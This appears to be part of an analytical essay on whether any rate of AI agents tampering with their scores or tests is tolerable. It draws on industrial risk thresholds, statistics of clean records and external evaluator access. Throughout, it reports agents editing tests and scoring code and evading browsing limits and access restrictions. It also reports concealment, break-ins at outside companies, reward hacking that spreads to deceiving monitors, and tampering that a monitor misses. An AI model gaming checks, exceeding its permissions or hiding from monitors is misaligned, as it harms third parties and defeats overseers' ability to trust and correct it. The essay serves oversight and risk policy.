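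Both companies announced steps in this direction. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its findings. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access under the pilot was much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

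Two of the OpenAI pilots are directly relevant to measuring tampering. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo will look for such attempts during internal deployment and examine whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable, which is close to measuring a monitor's sensitivity.

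The assessors' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Companies had a lot of control over earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. The newer terms are more open, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that they still leave gaps in what readers are told.

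| Review | What the reviewers could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and redacted nothing |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Non-public evidence, with high access | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR could disclose this |
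| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Training, evaluations and internal deployment, within agreed limits | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Publishing a tampering rate should carry less of that risk. An assessor could read a random sample of unflagged sessions and publish the number of missed cases and the share of the fleet that the monitor covers, without releasing any transcripts. No rule yet requires this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

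## Whether any rate of tampering is tolerable

A developer who has measured the tampering rate accurately still has to decide whether it is low enough. Industries whose failures can kill people have faced this question for decades, and they generally accept some risk under strict conditions.

### What "tolerable" means in other industries

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained its approach in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It sorts risks into three bands. These are its guidelines for an individual's risk of death:

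| Band | Risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless someone can reduce the risk, with rare exceptions |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue, on conditions |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action, unless a reasonable measure is available |

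HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it to secure some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. It stresses that this is not the same as "acceptable". The people who create the risk have to assess it on the best available evidence, keep it as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP principle) and review it periodically in case better controls become available. HSE said in 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the framework.

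Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, a company can usually reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Meeting the upper limit on risk is therefore not enough. In 1999–2000, about one in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of one in 1,000.

HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk. If it is good practice to fit a guard on a machine, the company must fit one even if the machine runs only briefly. The closest equivalent for tampering is a lock on the scoring code, which stopped agents from altering their scores in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment. By HSE's standard, a developer could not leave the code editable just because few agents were likely to tamper with it.

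A low average is not enough to make a risk tolerable either. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas in British homes was one in 1.5 million a year, which is in the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took enforcement action because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants at much greater risk. Similarly, a fleet with a low overall tampering rate could include a small group of sessions where the risk of tampering is too high to justify running them.

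American aviation guidance from 1988 limits the probability of failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely, which should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. For a system that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million.

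Engineers calculate failure rates mainly for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For design faults, including software faults, IEC 61508 relies largely on rules about how engineers develop and check the system. A design fault is present in every copy from the start, and whether it causes a failure depends on the conditions in which the copy is used. A model's tendency to tamper is more like a design fault than a worn part, so a developer who adopts a numerical limit from engineering should also adopt the development rules.

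### Thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit for AI. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. For tampering, it might be "no more than one break-in at another company per ten years". A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards, which for tampering might be "able to escape from its test environment".

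They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because society cares about harm rather than capability. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so they recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. They also see an advantage in choosing a limit early, since a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable.

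A limit also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. A developer required to keep tampering below 1% could meet the requirement by calculating the rate per attempt instead of per agent, or by not counting edits to tests as tampering. Any limit would therefore have to specify what counts as tampering and what the denominator is, as well as the maximum rate.

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) largely lets companies choose their own limits. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, include a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria.

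Anthropic expresses its judgements of risk in words, so two people can agree that a risk is "low" even when their estimates of its size differ by a factor of 100. In October 2025, the company described a commitment to show that it had reduced misalignment risks to "acceptable levels" in future models above a certain capability. In its August 2026 risk report, it argued that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It nevertheless raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Koessler and colleagues note that regulators in other industries very rarely use thresholds expressed in words.

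### Nobody can demonstrate a rate of zero

The most basic argument for a tolerable rate is that testing can never prove that a fleet will not tamper. If each trial has a probability p of tampering, the chance of n independent trials without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

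By the statistical rule of three, a thousand trials without tampering show that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is probably below one in a million takes about three million such trials. If one trial involves tampering, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

A fleet that runs a million sessions a day could provide three million in three days. But the developer would have to recognise tampering whenever it occurred, and the sessions would have to be independent and typical of later use.

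Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 how much a clean record says about the future, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a program has run for a time t without failing, and nobody had a strong opinion about its reliability beforehand. The chance that it will run for a further time u without failing is then

t / (t + u)

After a month without tampering, the chance of another such month is only 50%. A developer would need 99 years without tampering to be 99% sure that the next year will be the same. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot support claims as strong as aviation's one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, and doubted that other kinds of evidence could fill so large a gap.

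Both results assume that the system and its use stay the same, but developers replace models every few months. According to Redwood Research, the successful deployments of earlier models are a reason to expect a new model to be safe only if those deployments were representative, and a gain in capability makes them less so. A developer therefore cannot simply combine the clean records of successive models.

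These limits support the claim that some risk will always remain, but they do not show that any particular rate is tolerable. They also make a very low rate almost as hard to demonstrate as a rate of zero.

### What it costs to prevent minor cases

A second argument for tolerating some tampering is that preventing all of it is difficult and has drawbacks. Rogero says it is usually not feasible to prevent every form of cheating, and Wang and Huang advise against trying to eliminate reward hacking entirely. Stronger safeguards can also slow agents down or make honest work harder, as hidden tests did in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

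The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle gives a way to decide when to stop reducing tampering. Suppose a developer runs a million sessions a day and agents tamper in 10,000 of them, or 1%. Each case spoils a test result that costs $2 to repair, for a total of $20,000 a day. A lock that prevents 90% of cases costs $5,000 a day, so the developer should install it. Having people read every session would prevent the remaining 1,000 cases, but it would cost $5 million a day to avoid $2,000 in damage. By the usual ALARP standard, the developer could reasonably tolerate those cases.

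This conclusion depends on the cases being minor, and many are. An edited test in an isolated folder harms nobody if someone restores the file and runs the test again. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes milder misbehaviour outside the company's own systems: Claude used link-shortening services to evade a limit in its browsing tool, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a token, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. According to the company, the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. They show that an agent can exceed its permissions without causing great harm, though they are not cases of reward tampering.

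In an April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had shown active concealment in rare cases. Anthropic called this behaviour undesirable but did not believe it implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm. This position is close to the tolerable band in HSE's scheme, because the company accepted the model with a known fault while planning to improve its safeguards.

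### One catastrophe in a million cases

Now suppose that one case of tampering in a million is catastrophic. For example, an agent looking for the answers to a test might disable a hospital's computers. The fleet has 10,000 cases a day, so it causes a catastrophe every 100 days on average. The general formula is

catastrophes per day = sessions per day × tampering rate × share of cases that are catastrophic

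The average time between catastrophes changes as follows:

| Tampering rate | 1 case in 10,000 is catastrophic | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 1% | 1 day | 100 days | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 10 days | 2.7 years | 274 years |

A rate that sounds strict can still produce frequent disasters in a large fleet. With a 1% tampering rate and one catastrophe per million cases of tampering, the risk is one in 100 million per session. If each session lasts an hour, that is only ten times aviation's limit. If the fleet met aviation's limit exactly, it would still cause a catastrophe every 2.7 years.

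If a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the earlier decision about human review also looks different. The 1,000 cases that remain after the lock carry an expected catastrophic loss of $1 million a day, in addition to the $2,000 of spoiled tests. Review costs five times as much as the loss it would prevent, and it is now debatable whether that is grossly disproportionate. If one case in 100,000 is catastrophic, the expected loss is $10 million a day at the same tampering rate, and review is clearly worthwhile.

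In the formula, cutting the tampering rate tenfold has the same effect as cutting the catastrophic share tenfold. In practice, the share deserves more attention because a developer's estimate of it could be much further from the truth. An estimated rate of 1% can be at most 100 times too low, while an estimated share of one in a million could be thousands of times too low, and ordinary monitoring would give little warning of the error.

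The chance of serious harm depends heavily on what an agent can reach. Anthropic's wider search found about one incident of unauthorised access per 120 million transcripts. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Neither figure can go into the formula, because both are shares of runs or transcripts rather than of tampering cases, and the harms may not be equally severe. But they show that a share from one setting may not hold in another.

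A developer who relies on the formula can also misjudge the effect of a remedy. Suppose retraining halves the number of cases, but only by stopping agents from editing unit tests. Catastrophes would remain just as frequent and would make up twice the share of the remaining cases. Taking away internet access and unnecessary credentials, on the other hand, might leave the tampering rate unchanged but prevent most of the serious harm.

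### Learning about severity without a disaster

The rule of three applies to severity too. To show that fewer than one case in a million is catastrophic, the developer would need about three million cases without a catastrophe, which would take 300 days at 10,000 cases a day. If the true share were one in a million, the fleet would cause three catastrophes on average in that time, so a developer cannot responsibly measure the share by waiting.

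Milder incidents can provide earlier evidence. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Its argument about reversible threats relies partly on the expectation that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, giving the company several chances to notice and respond. If a monitor has an independent 45% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.7% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. If the agent can do irreversible harm in a single attempt, the monitor has only a 45% chance of catching it, and catching it afterwards may not help.

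Repeated attempts are also less useful as a warning if agents wait for a good opportunity. Redwood Research argues that misaligned agents might try to spread their goals mainly when they have one. A developer could then see few failed attempts before a successful one. The argument applies more to deliberate plans than to ordinary tampering, since an agent that edits a test because it is stuck is unlikely to be so selective.

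Minor cases can also share a cause with severe ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the cybersecurity incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, so the behaviour was familiar before it caused break-ins, and largely the setting had changed. This does not prove that the earlier judgement of low risk was wrong, since none of the incidents was a catastrophe. But a developer who tolerates a behaviour because it has been harmless should state the settings in which it was harmless, and reconsider the decision before agents work in other settings.

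Many agents in a fleet may also tamper at once, because they share faults. HSE has a separate limit for single events with many victims. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year, whatever the risk to each individual. A standard for fleets would likewise need to limit how often many agents may tamper at once, as well as the average rate. HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", so there may be no tolerable rate for tampering that could lead to the worst outcomes.

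### Tampering that earns a reward in training

Everything so far assumes that the rate of tampering stays constant while the developer decides how to respond. That may be true of a fleet with fixed weights, but it is unlikely during reinforcement learning, where successful tampering makes further tampering more likely.

A small rate of tampering could grow quickly. Suppose 1% of attempts involve tampering and always score 1, while honest attempts score 0.5 on average. If each round of training changes how common each kind of attempt is in proportion to its score, the ratio of tampering to honest attempts doubles every round. Tampering makes up about 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Real training is slower and less regular than this simple model, but tampering still grows whenever it scores higher than honest work.

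The developer can give a score of zero to any tampering it detects. Suppose nine-tenths of the original cases use a trick that the monitor always catches, and the rest use one that it always misses. The detected trick disappears after one round. The other grows from 0.1% of attempts to about half after ten rounds, while the monitor reports no tampering. In training, then, the rate of undetected tampering, which the developer cannot see, matters more than the overall rate.

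Tampering in training may lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Rogero cites Anthropic research, published in November 2025, in which a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, interfere with monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. If that happens in other models, tolerating minor tampering in training increases the share of later cases that are severe, and the two numbers in the formula are no longer independent.

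A test result spoiled by tampering may cost $2 to repair in ordinary work, but in training it can alter the weights of every agent in the next fleet. This is the best reason to set a much stricter limit for training than for use. The distinction disappears if the developer later trains a model on transcripts from ordinary work, as many do, without first removing those that involve tampering.

### Who answers for a rate

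Describing tampering as a base rate can sound like an excuse. If tampering is treated as a natural event that occurs in 1% of sessions, a developer whose agent breaks into another company's servers can call it bad luck. The defect view avoids this problem because a defect is something the manufacturer made and should fix.

In public health, a water company is responsible for the quality of its water even if it cannot predict which child will fall ill. Rose's distinction between individual cases and population rates makes this responsibility clearer, since often only an authority can change the causes of a high rate. HSE lists accountability among its principles of good regulation, and the duty to reduce a risk falls on whoever runs the activity that creates it.

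A developer has far more control over its agents than a health authority has over people. It chooses their weights, tasks, tools and permissions, and can stop all the agents. A developer that runs tests without its usual protections, as OpenAI did in July, has chosen a higher rate of tampering, even though it cannot predict which agent will misbehave.

The reply is weaker where no independent authority exists. A health department does not usually profit from dirty water, but an AI company may measure its own tampering rate, decide whether the rate is tolerable and earn money from the fleet. For this kind of reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Outside reviewers can help, but they sometimes disagree with the company about whether it has reached a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's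 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models covered by the report was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The tolerable rate also depends on who bears the harm. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for members of the public than for workers, because the public has the risk imposed on it. By the same reasoning, a developer may accept spoiled results in its own experiments, but it has much less right to accept break-ins at companies like Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's tests.

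A tolerable rate of tampering does not excuse individual cases. Aviation has a numerical limit for catastrophic failures, but investigators still examine every major crash to find the cause and check whether other planes have the same fault. A developer could likewise fully investigate severe tampering and compensate anyone harmed, even if the fleet's rate was within its limit.
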